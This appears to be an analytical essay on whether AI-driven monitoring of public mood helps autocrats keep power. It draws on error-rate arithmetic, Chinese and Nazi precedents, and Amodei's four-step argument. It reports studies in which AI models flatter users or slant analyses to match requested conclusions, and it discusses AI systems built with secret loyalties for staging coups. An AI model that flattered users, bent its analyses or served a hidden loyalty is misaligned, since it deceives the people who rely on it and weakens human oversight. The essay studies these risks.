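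But errors are rarely independent. A second program that reads the same sarcastic post will probably misread it in the same way. If it wrongly confirms half of the innocent people, about 5,000 of them stay on the list, and only 2 per cent of the people on it are threats. A police officer who visits people or looks up their travel records has different evidence, but this takes time. At half an hour per person, checking the original list would keep three officers busy for a year. In a country of 1.4 billion people, checking the results of one scan a year would take about 4,200 officers, which a large police state could easily employ, but a weekly scan would take more than 200,000.

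Jennifer Pan told Truex that Chinese officials will accept a great many false alarms, even to the point of mass internment, to avoid missing a real threat. She doubts that surveillance will provoke much backlash if its mistakes harm only a small part of the population. Margaret Roberts added in the same interview that more accurate surveillance might cause less anger and therefore be stronger.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main evidence that false alarms are harmful comes from China's health codes, which determined during the pandemic whether people could travel or even leave home. Some people got a red code and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. These cases show that arbitrary restrictions make people angry. They are weaker evidence about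 searches for dissidents, because the codes were meant to find infections, and the Henan officials knew whom they were stopping.

### Counting a mood instead of finding suspects

A mood report can give an accurate overall figure even if it misclassifies some people. Suppose 20 per cent of a population is discontented, and a program correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the discontented and the contented. It will correctly count 18 per cent of the population as discontented and wrongly add 8 per cent, for a total of 26 per cent. Officials who know these error rates can recover the true figure in the same way as for critical posts: (26 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 20 per cent.

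Yet 8 of every 26 people the program counted as discontented are content. The same results would make an accurate mood report, but if they were used to list discontented people, nearly a third of the names would be wrong.

The correction works well here because discontent is common. In the earlier search for threats, which are rare, the system flags 1.01 per cent of the population, and it would flag 1.02 per cent if the number of threats doubled. If officials thought the system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent people when the true rate was 1.1 per cent, their corrected estimate of the number of threats would be about eleven times too high. Software can therefore measure widespread anger about prices much better than the number of people ready to riot.

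Error rates can also change when an office switches to a new model or rewords its instructions. Baumann and colleagues, cited in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), repeated 37 text-labelling tasks with 18 models and found that the choice of model or wording could reverse a statistical conclusion. If an update raised the share of contented people misclassified as discontented from 10 to 15 per cent, the old correction would put discontent at 25 per cent although nobody's mood had changed. Officials could prevent this by having people label a new sample after every update.

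### Can software replace self-interested officials?

Roberts suggested to Truex that AI "might reduce" the principal-agent problem in surveillance, which is the difficulty of getting someone to do a job for you when his interests differ from yours and you can't easily check his work. An extreme case is the Nazi official who was responsible for morale in his district and also reported on it.

The gain could be large where reports pass through many offices. Suppose four offices stand between the citizen and the ruler, and each leaves out a fifth of the bad news it receives. Only 41 per cent of the bad news will reach the ruler (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If one model in the capital read the original posts and also left out a fifth, the ruler would get 80 per cent. A suspicious ruler could also have the model reread the same posts under different instructions and compare the results, which is much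 harder to do with a clerk.

This works only if the originals reach the capital. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting disease. According to *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), local officials didn't use it when a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019. Until important local political meetings were over, they kept announcing that there were no new cases.

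Online posts are harder for a local government to withhold, because the platforms store them. The central government could order platforms to send it a copy of every post before anyone could have it deleted. Offices like the one in eastern China that got 286 critical posts removed in a week would then be unable to keep such posts from the central government, so Roberts's suggestion is most convincing for social media.

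The claim that AI can get around filtered reports is less convincing when local officials produce the figures themselves. Xi Jinping presented his campaign against rural poverty as a victory for big data and AI. He later acknowledged that some officials had moved people from rural homes into city flats to improve the statistics, and that those people were falling back into poverty. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that how officials distort figures depends on what leaders ask for. Officials who must show stability may suppress alerts, while those who must show vigilance may exaggerate threats. Combining their figures in a model would not easily reveal which they had done.

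The companies that sell the software have little reason to hide complaints from a client, but Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to overstate how reliable their products are. A ministry could test a product on posts whose meaning its staff already knew, but if the product failed, the official who chose it would have to report his own bad purchase.

Censorship may also filter the reports. Pan says that Chinese rules require every model on the domestic market to censor, and that the models' answers clearly changed after the rules took effect. Even if a security ministry could get an exemption, someone there would have to ask for a model that wrote freely about Xi, and might reasonably worry about how the request would look.

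### Models that agree with their users

Even a model with complete data may flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who answered the same requests for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than the people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

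Many of those models are now old, and newer ones resist at least one kind of pressure. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on everyday choices, such as what to call a cat. Recent models were often less likely to agree with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than to answer yes to a neutral question. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. A minister who writes that he has concluded the protests are a foreign plot, and then asks whether they are, is using this second form, which models resist least. Agreeing about a cat's name is harmless, though, and models may resist more when the facts contradict the user.

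A model can also agree too readily because of what it knows about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with claims they should have challenged. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised this share by about 7 percentage points. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model with an automatic grader that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the grader de-emphasized those values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. But a government that trained its own models to promote harmony could unintentionally make them agree when they shouldn't.

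Tests in which models analyse data are closer to writing a mood report. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of four sets of invented results and collected 480 reports on them. When the request was neutral, only one report in 120 got the facts wrong. When the instructions demanded brutal criticism, the model cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 reports, citing reasons such as sample size, although nobody had told it to write anything false. An official could distort a mood report in the same way by asking for extreme scepticism about any sign of unrest. A real rise in anger might then look like a flaw in the data.

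Slanted instructions can also change a report's conclusion while barely changing its numbers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two AI agents analyse survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. When the instructions told one of them, Claude Code, to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent, although its estimates hardly changed. A ruler who read only the summary of such a report would be misled, though checking the tables might prevent this.

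Slanted requests can distort numerical estimates too. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models invented data in which hospitals had raised their prices after a merger. The estimated increase was smaller when the request began "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". The effect was generally largest in the models that were most accurate when given a neutral request. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all shifted in the same direction. Buying a second model from another company is therefore a poor check if both get the same slanted instructions.

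It is less clear whether merely mentioning a belief to an AI agent changes its conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents that the researcher opposed immigration, the agents changed their methods but not their conclusions. Human researchers' conclusions from the same data had been associated with their views. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), however, agents with opposing beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from identical data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that the character assigned to an AI analyst could change the share of analyses supporting a hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points.

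A label on the data may sometimes be enough to bias how a model interprets it. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) presented the same election figures as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country, and concluded that agents can reason towards what they already believe. A model might similarly read more into complaints from a region with a reputation for rebellion than into the same complaints from a loyal one.

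The best protection in these studies is a neutrally worded request. A ruler could approve one set of instructions and forbid his officials to change it. He would still have to trust the few people who ran the system, so the principal-agent problem would shrink but not disappear. Laperruque, in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement*, worries that police forces will come to rely on "a digital yes man" and wants independent reviewers to examine the tools they use. A dictator could appoint reviewers too, but they might be as afraid of him as the officials they were checking.

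### Will a ruler believe the machine?

Nazi party officials could dismiss the SD's reports by arguing that its men gained from finding discontent. A program has no career to advance, so a ruler might take bad news from it more seriously. There is no direct evidence on how rulers would respond. Cheng and colleagues found that identical advice about a quarrel affected people about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. Flattering advice had more influence on those who considered the adviser objective. A reputation for objectivity could therefore make flattery from an AI more dangerous than flattery from a courtier, whose motives are easier to guess.

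Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research that found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake become less willing to rely on it. Any ruler who gets regular warnings from an AI system will also get some false ones, and these would give him an excuse to ignore the next warning.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, offer some hope for a ruler who wants honest advice. They had 1,500 people make decisions of 30 kinds, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and recorded each person's initial leaning. The AI flattered them, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who talked to the AI ended up further from their initial leanings, on average, than people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the AI's answers outweighed the flattery. Of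 the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the opposite.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people didn't prefer a more flattering version of the AI, and that models showed no clear trend towards more flattery over time. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted and preferred the flattering model. The subject may explain part of the difference, since those participants were discussing quarrels in which they might have been at fault. A ruler asking whether his people have turned against him is more like someone discussing a quarrel than someone asking about an investment. His human advisers may flatter him even more than the AI would, though.

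Whether a ruler acts on warnings can matter more than how accurate they are. In the earlier example of a ruler facing a one-in-five chance of revolt, a perfect report was worth 14 and a report that was right 80 per cent of the time was worth 6.4. If he acts on only 40 per cent of the perfect report's warnings, it is worth 14 × 0.4 = 5.6, which is less than the less accurate report is worth if he always acts on its warnings.

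A ruler can also believe a report and carry on regardless. Vladimir Putin's secret poll measured Russians' wish for peace talks, and software that measured it more precisely would probably not have changed his mind about the war.

Farrell and colleagues argue that a leader's ideology will shape what the software looks for and how officials interpret the results, so the data he sees will reflect his own prejudices. They consider this worse than a ruler ignoring his reports. One of their examples is a program that learns from arrest records to identify likely dissidents. Two districts might have equal numbers of dissidents, but police prejudice has put 60 officers in the first and 40 in the second. If each officer makes one arrest, the first district will appear 50% more dangerous than the second. A program that assigns officers in proportion to arrests will keep the split at 60 to 40 indefinitely,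 and each new set of records will seem to justify it.

A program that concentrates officers more heavily in the district that appears worse will increase the error. If it assigns officers in proportion to the square of the arrests, the first district will get 69 of the 100 officers in the next round, then 84, then 96. In a democracy, people in that district could protest or go to court with some chance of success. Farrell and colleagues argue that leaders in a dictatorship are unlikely to notice such bias, because their officials and algorithms have the same biases.

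The essay appeared in 2022, before ChatGPT, and Farrell has since described its arguments as "plausibility claims". He pointed to Yang's experiment for evidence, but Yang tested a censorship program, not the beliefs of a ruler. Rulers also deceive themselves without AI. The essay itself mentions Putin's decision to invade Ukraine, which seems to have rested on misjudging both Ukrainian morale and his own army.

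The spiral also occurs only if the ruler has no other source that contradicts the software. China's leaders still have petitions, informers and journalists who write secret reports for them. They would be more likely to delude themselves if they let these channels decline because software was cheaper.

Software may also make it easier to suppress bad news unnoticed. When the SD's national reports stopped in 1944, all their recipients knew they had lost a source. Today, an aide who wanted to spare a ruler could add a sentence to the model's instructions telling it to leave out bad news. The reports would keep arriving on time, and the ruler might never learn why they had become more positive.

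## The argument from mood surveillance to lasting power

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks future AI could read public opinion far better than today's systems do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he imagines an AI that looks across billions of conversations. It "could gauge public sentiment, detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out" while they were still small. His argument from there to lasting power has four steps:

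1. AI can follow a population's mood continuously.
2. A ruler who follows it can act before an opposition forms.
3. AI can also replace the people whose refusal to cooperate has ended regimes in the past.
4. Concentrated power could therefore last much longer than it has before.

The third step starts from Amodei's observation that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there is often a limit to how cruel those people are willing to be. He defines the "powerful AI" he is writing about as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to run as millions of copies. Tests of today's models therefore can't refute him, but they can show which difficulties would remain no matter how clever the model was.

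### Earlier versions of the argument

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar case in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. His highlights from it, posted on Econlib in 2005, begin with the comforting fact that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan then considered what might make a future regime more stable. His list, summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, includes better surveillance, longer-lived leaders, ways of engineering people's behaviour, and the absence of any freer country for people to compare with their own.

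Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admitted in a 2008 Econlib post that the estimate involved guesswork. He also warned that people who want a world government to manage global risks could be preparing the way for a worse one.

Other writers have focused on how long such power could last. Holden Karnofsky's case that this century may be the most important ever relies partly on "lock-in", the idea that advanced AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. He later named lock-in as one of the weakest points in that case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

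Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later wrote a much fuller treatment, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, because software can store its goals in many places, compare the copies and correct errors. A human dynasty can't do this, since each heir has their own ideas. But they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and let it defend itself, so they leave open how anyone would secure power in the first place.

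Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took up that problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems that are secretly loyal to a small group, and a small group that alone has access to the best AI. The show notes for Davidson's interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, put the likelihood of such coups at 10 per cent over the next 30 years. Hadshar's broader survey for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, adds economic routes to power and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening.

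Mood surveillance is a small part of this literature. Caplan lists surveillance among several causes, Finnveden and his colleagues make an argument that hardly depends on it, and the work on coups is mostly about who controls armed force. Amodei gives surveillance more attention, but he discusses it alongside autonomous weapons, propaganda and AI advice on strategy.

### Can AI know what people think?

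Existing models classify plain political writing well enough to track large changes in what people post. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be much more intrusive, breaking into almost any computer system, making sense of all the world's electronic messages and perhaps listening to in-person conversations. It could then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

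Recording nearly everyone would largely solve the problem that critics may post less than supporters, but people could still pretend. They speak more freely at home because they believe nobody is listening, and many would start to pretend there too once they learned that the state was. A secret system might record honest opinions for a while, but people would soon find out about it if the government arrested them for things they had said only at home.

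Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, described to Truex how this can become a spiral in which a government watches people a little, they find ways around it, and it then has to watch them more. Her colleague Jennifer Pan said that the models that help governments read also let everyone write far more, which may make it harder to pick out what people really think. If genuine posts are evenly split between supporters and critics, but two-fifths of all posts are machine-written praise, only 30 per cent of posts will be critical. Better models might recognise the fakes, but they will also write more convincing ones.

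A very intelligent system could probably infer a good deal about someone's unspoken opinions from their friends, reading and pauses. But in a country where people are afraid to say what they think, its owner, like the owners of today's models, would struggle to find true answers to check its guesses against.

### Can a ruler act before an opposition forms?

Acting early is easier against an organisation than against a crowd. A group planning a strike has to recruit people, choose a date and tell others, so an AI reading its messages would have plenty of evidence to find. The Chinese police were already acting early before current AI models existed. Roberts says they have shifted towards stopping people with a history of dissent before they act, and Pan points out that they did much of this without advanced technology.

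Spontaneous revolts give less warning. In the threshold models, one person's willingness to join can decide whether a protest spreads. Continuous monitoring would still help, because a ruler who learns within an hour that a queue has become a march depends less on predicting it.

But a ruler who detects unrest also needs to be able to respond to it. In Petrograd in 1917, about a week passed between the Women's Day march and the Tsar's abdication. The authorities could see the crowds from the first day and sent troops against them. They lost the capital when the garrison mutinied and joined the protesters. An AI that had detected the march an hour earlier would have made little difference unless it could also have identified which regiments the Tsar could trust.

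Pan argues that no new technology is bound to favour either governments or citizens. Social media, which many people called a "liberation technology" during the Arab Spring, helped people coordinate but did not bring lasting democracy. Roberts agrees, and expects AI to strengthen rulers in some ways and their opponents in others. For example, activists could use AI to search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption, work that once required an organisation the state could close down.

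That example may help a ruler more than it seems to. China's leaders value petitions partly because they expose corrupt local officials, and lawsuits built on AI searches would do the same. The lawsuits would give citizens some protection against their county government while also giving the national leadership information about it.

Amodei would probably reply that ordinary people can defend themselves only if they have comparably powerful AI. Pan notes that Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so people can run and modify the models privately. This helps with tasks such as searching documents, but it won't give a household the computing power of a state.

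### Can machines replace people who refuse?

Pan and Roberts draw their lesson from the history of the printing press and social media. Those technologies changed what people could say to each other, but a ruler who wanted to disperse a crowd still had to send men who might refuse. A fully automated army would remove that limit, so this history is weaker evidence about the third step than about the first two.

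A survey on the forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration*, describes how this limit worked. Anyone who seized power needed soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall, and each of them had to guess what the others would do. AI agents that obeyed reliably would remove that uncertainty. Hadshar extends the argument to workers, saying that if machines do the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings would lose their effect because people would have no labour to withhold and no force to match the state's.

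Rulers have found ways around reluctant soldiers before. In January 2026, Iran's government brought in foreign militias, who had fewer ties to the people in the streets. But foreign fighters are still people who want pay and may go home. Machines that carry out every order would be a much larger change, though no government has enough of them to control a country.

Machines would also make the ruler dependent on whoever builds them. Hadshar describes how a company or a foreign government could hide a secret loyalty in a military AI system and use it to stage a coup. Pan makes a similar but milder point about surveillance: governments that rely on Chinese or American models could lose access whenever the supplier chooses. A government that has already downloaded a model can keep running it, but the supplier can still withhold the next one. A dictator who replaced 100,000 soldiers with machines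 might therefore find a few dozen engineers as dangerous to him as his generals used to be. If he feared that the AI might pursue its own aims, he might not trust it with weapons at all.

These risks make automated force less attractive to a cautious ruler, but they don't restore the public's power, because if the engineers overthrow him, they will control the machines.

### What is a mood report worth when force is cheap?

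If the third step of Amodei's argument is true, the first two hardly matter, because a ruler whom nobody can resist doesn't need to know who wants to resist. The steps therefore depend on one another less than they appear to.

In the earlier example, a ruler faced a one-in-five chance of a revolt that would lose him 100, and he could prevent it with a concession that would lose him 30. Suppose automated forces can now defeat the revolt, reducing his loss from it to D. Without a report, he never concedes and loses 0.2 × D on average. With a perfect report, he concedes just before each revolt and loses 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average. The report is worth the difference, 0.2 × D − 6, which falls to zero when D is 30. If D is lower still, the report remains worthless, because he would rather crush the revolt than concede even if he knew it was coming.

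| Loss if a revolt breaks out | Worth of a perfect report | Worth of a report that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 6.4 |
| 70 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 or less | 0 | 0 |

The less accurate report loses its value sooner, at a loss of 60, because half of its warnings are false and a wasted concession starts to lose more than it saves.

Information about individuals keeps some value for longer than information about public mood. If defeating a revolt costs 20 and arresting its organisers beforehand costs 5, a perfect warning that names them saves 0.2 × (20 − 5) = 3. So as force gets cheaper, a ruler who thinks only of his own survival should lose interest in what the public wants before he loses interest in identifying individuals.

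Mood reports would matter most while a ruler still depended on people but was on the way to replacing them. Suppose this takes ten years and he has a 4 per cent chance of losing power each year. His chance of keeping power for the whole period is 0.96^10, or about 66 per cent. If better information halved the yearly risk, his chance would rise to about 82 per cent. Nobody has shown that mood reports can halve the risk, but even a modest improvement would be important if his power then became permanent.

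During those years he would especially want to know the mood of his own forces. If a report identified the regiments most likely to refuse orders, he could replace those first. That could make him safe from mutiny long before he had automated the whole army, and the public might see only a modernisation programme.

The fourth step also depends on more than surveillance. Stalin and Mao both held power until they died, and their successors relaxed the terror. Even perfect information about the public mood would not have prevented their deaths. Hadshar suggests that a government run by AI could preserve a dead leader's values, and that a single world power would have no foreign enemies to fear. Both ideas are speculative and concern what happens after a ruler has defeated his opponents at home.

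### Reports that only one person reads

In 1989, the reports that warned communist leaders of public anger also helped their colleagues remove them. AI could make such reports safer for a ruler because he would no longer need a department of analysts to write them. He could use a system that answered only him, and get the full benefit of the reports without the added risk that colleagues would use them in a coup.

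His rivals would still have their own impressions of the public mood, but these are harder to act on. Imagine a minister who will join a plot only if he is at least 70 per cent sure that the public has turned against the leader. He starts out 50 per cent sure. A bleak secret report that is right 80 per cent of the time would make him 80 per cent sure. The impressions he gets from his driver and relatives are right only 60 per cent of the time, so even bleak ones would leave him 60 per cent sure, and he would not join.

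If he talks to a colleague who has an equally bleak impression from a different source, he becomes 69 per cent sure. A second such colleague, with another separate source, raises that to 77 per cent. Three ministers can learn almost as much from each other as from the report, but one of them has to start the conversation, and he could go to prison if he picks the wrong colleague. When the report was circulated, they did not need to have that conversation.

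Keeping the reports secret has its own drawbacks for the ruler. If he shows colleagues the good reports and hides the bad ones, they will soon learn that silence means bad news, so he has to hide them all. Even then, his decisions can reveal what he has read, as when he suddenly sends meat to a province and the cabinet guesses why. And if he reads the reports alone, nobody can tell him when the system has mistaken sarcasm for praise.

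The ruler would also need to stop his security chief from producing a similar report, since many agencies can collect public posts and summarise them with ordinary models. Keeping the report to one reader therefore requires control of the data and the software, which somebody has to exercise for him. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, a company supplies the AI systems for a powerful government council, and its security rules determine what information the other council members see. A ruler who relied on such a company might think he was the only reader when the company had already read the report.

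### A ruler who listens

Suppose instead that a ruler reads the public mood accurately and gives people what they want. Clinics open on time, prices stay low and most people are content, but they have no lawful way to remove him. Many would prefer this to an elected government that let the clinics close, and it isn't obvious who is harmed.

Hadshar thinks there would still be harm. She argues that, on some philosophical views, having a say in decisions is valuable in itself, and that a few rulers would represent a narrower range of values than a whole population. They might also impose moral errors that open disagreement would have corrected, as if Victorian moral blind spots had been made permanent. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a related argument that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master can stop being kind at any time.

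People who care only about how well lives go may not accept that argument, but they have a practical reason to worry. A ruler has an interest in keeping people content while they can hurt him by rebelling, or by working badly and paying less tax. Automation would remove both threats. Hadshar's one consolation is that a completely secure ruler would also have no rational need to censor or torture anyone, though he might do so from spite or ideology. His subjects would then depend entirely on his character and that of his successors.

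The best available evidence doesn't suggest that rulers become more generous when they are better informed, even while they are vulnerable. Xu found that in China, welfare spending grew more slowly where the police had the new Golden Shield system. But that system mainly identified individuals, so a ruler who learned only about grievances might behave differently.

Accurate reports on the public mood could also lead a well-meaning ruler to mistreat a minority. Suppose one policy leaves 95 per cent of people content and puts the other 5 per cent in camps, while another leaves 90 per cent content and puts nobody in a camp. A ruler who wanted the highest contentment figure would choose the first. Elected governments mistreat minorities too, but the victims may have courts, newspapers and rival politicians to turn to.

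A ruler may also find it cheaper to change people's mood than their circumstances. Amodei fears that an AI that had known someone for years could push them towards almost any opinion. Pan doubts that persuasion works as well in ordinary life, where many messages compete for people's attention, as it does in experiments. But a ruler who controlled the only permitted AI would face much less competition. His reports could then accurately show that people were satisfied with their hospitals even as the hospitals got worse.

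### Laws and company rules

Amodei calls mass surveillance of a country's own people a "bright red line" and wants laws against it even in democracies. He points out that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches, probably wouldn't stop the government from recording every conversation on public streets. This mattered little when nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could use them to infer most citizens' loyalties. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he adds that American agencies can buy data people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, a loophole he wants Congress to close.

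Such laws would be most useful against files on individuals. A count of complaints by county does much less harm, and governments have good reasons to want one, so a sensible law might allow the count but forbid linking it to names. Roberts warns that this boundary is hard to maintain. Many people in China support facial recognition because it helps catch criminals, and the police can easily extend a system built for crime to politics.

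AI companies can also restrict what customers do with their models, and in early 2026 such restrictions led to an open conflict between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department and said that this agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

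If Amodei is right about street recordings and purchased data, a good deal of mass surveillance is already lawful. A contract allowing "all lawful purposes" would therefore permit it, and only an explicit restriction in the contract would forbid it. The dispute also shows how weak a contract is when the customer is a government that can punish the supplier and turn to a competitor. Amodei has a commercial interest in which uses are allowed, because Anthropic sells to American defence and intelligence agencies, although in this case keeping its restrictions cost the company business.

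Company rules do even less against governments that run open models on their own computers. Amodei's preferred measure against China is to stop selling it advanced chips, and he compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Stopping them might delay an automated army, but it would hardly affect mood reports, since small, cheap models can already sort millions of posts.

Since automated force makes the public mood irrelevant to a ruler's survival, limits on force may protect people better than limits on mood surveillance. Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons at home, including for the police, and letting courts or a legal review panel switch off those used abroad. The LessWrong survey suggests requiring several people to authorise important actions, and giving AI systems different loyalties so that they check each other. Each proposal is meant to restore the check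 that exists when soldiers can refuse orders. They all have to be in place before a ruler controls the courts, because afterwards he could appoint the review panel himself. Roberts told Truex that there is no AI substitute for elections, the rule of law or the separation of powers.

### Private talk and public figures

Encrypted messaging, which only the sender and receiver can read, protects people in a different way, by keeping their most candid messages from the government and letting critics find each other. This protection fails if the police seize a phone, if an informer joins the group, or if AI becomes as good at breaking into devices as Amodei expects. Encryption also means that a responsive government learns less about what people need, but citizens who want something from the state can still write to it openly.

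Another possibility is to publish the mood data. A ruler's colleagues and opponents would then know as much as he did, so he would lose the advantage of being the only reader. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, much of a ruler's danger comes from opponents who can't tell whether he is popular, so a popular ruler should welcome credible figures. An unpopular ruler would want to stop their publication, and people would notice if he did.

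But publishing the figures could backfire if they were wrong. In the earlier example, the country was evenly divided, but silence and pretence made support for the government look like 66 per cent. In a secret report, that error would mislead only the ruler. If he published it, opponents would read that they were about a third of the country when they were half, and some who might have spoken up would keep quiet. An independent body would therefore have to produce the figures. It would need to use random samples and question methods that hide individual answers, and leave out groups so small that readers could identify the people in them. A democracy could set up such a body now, while voters could still remove a government that closed it for its findings.
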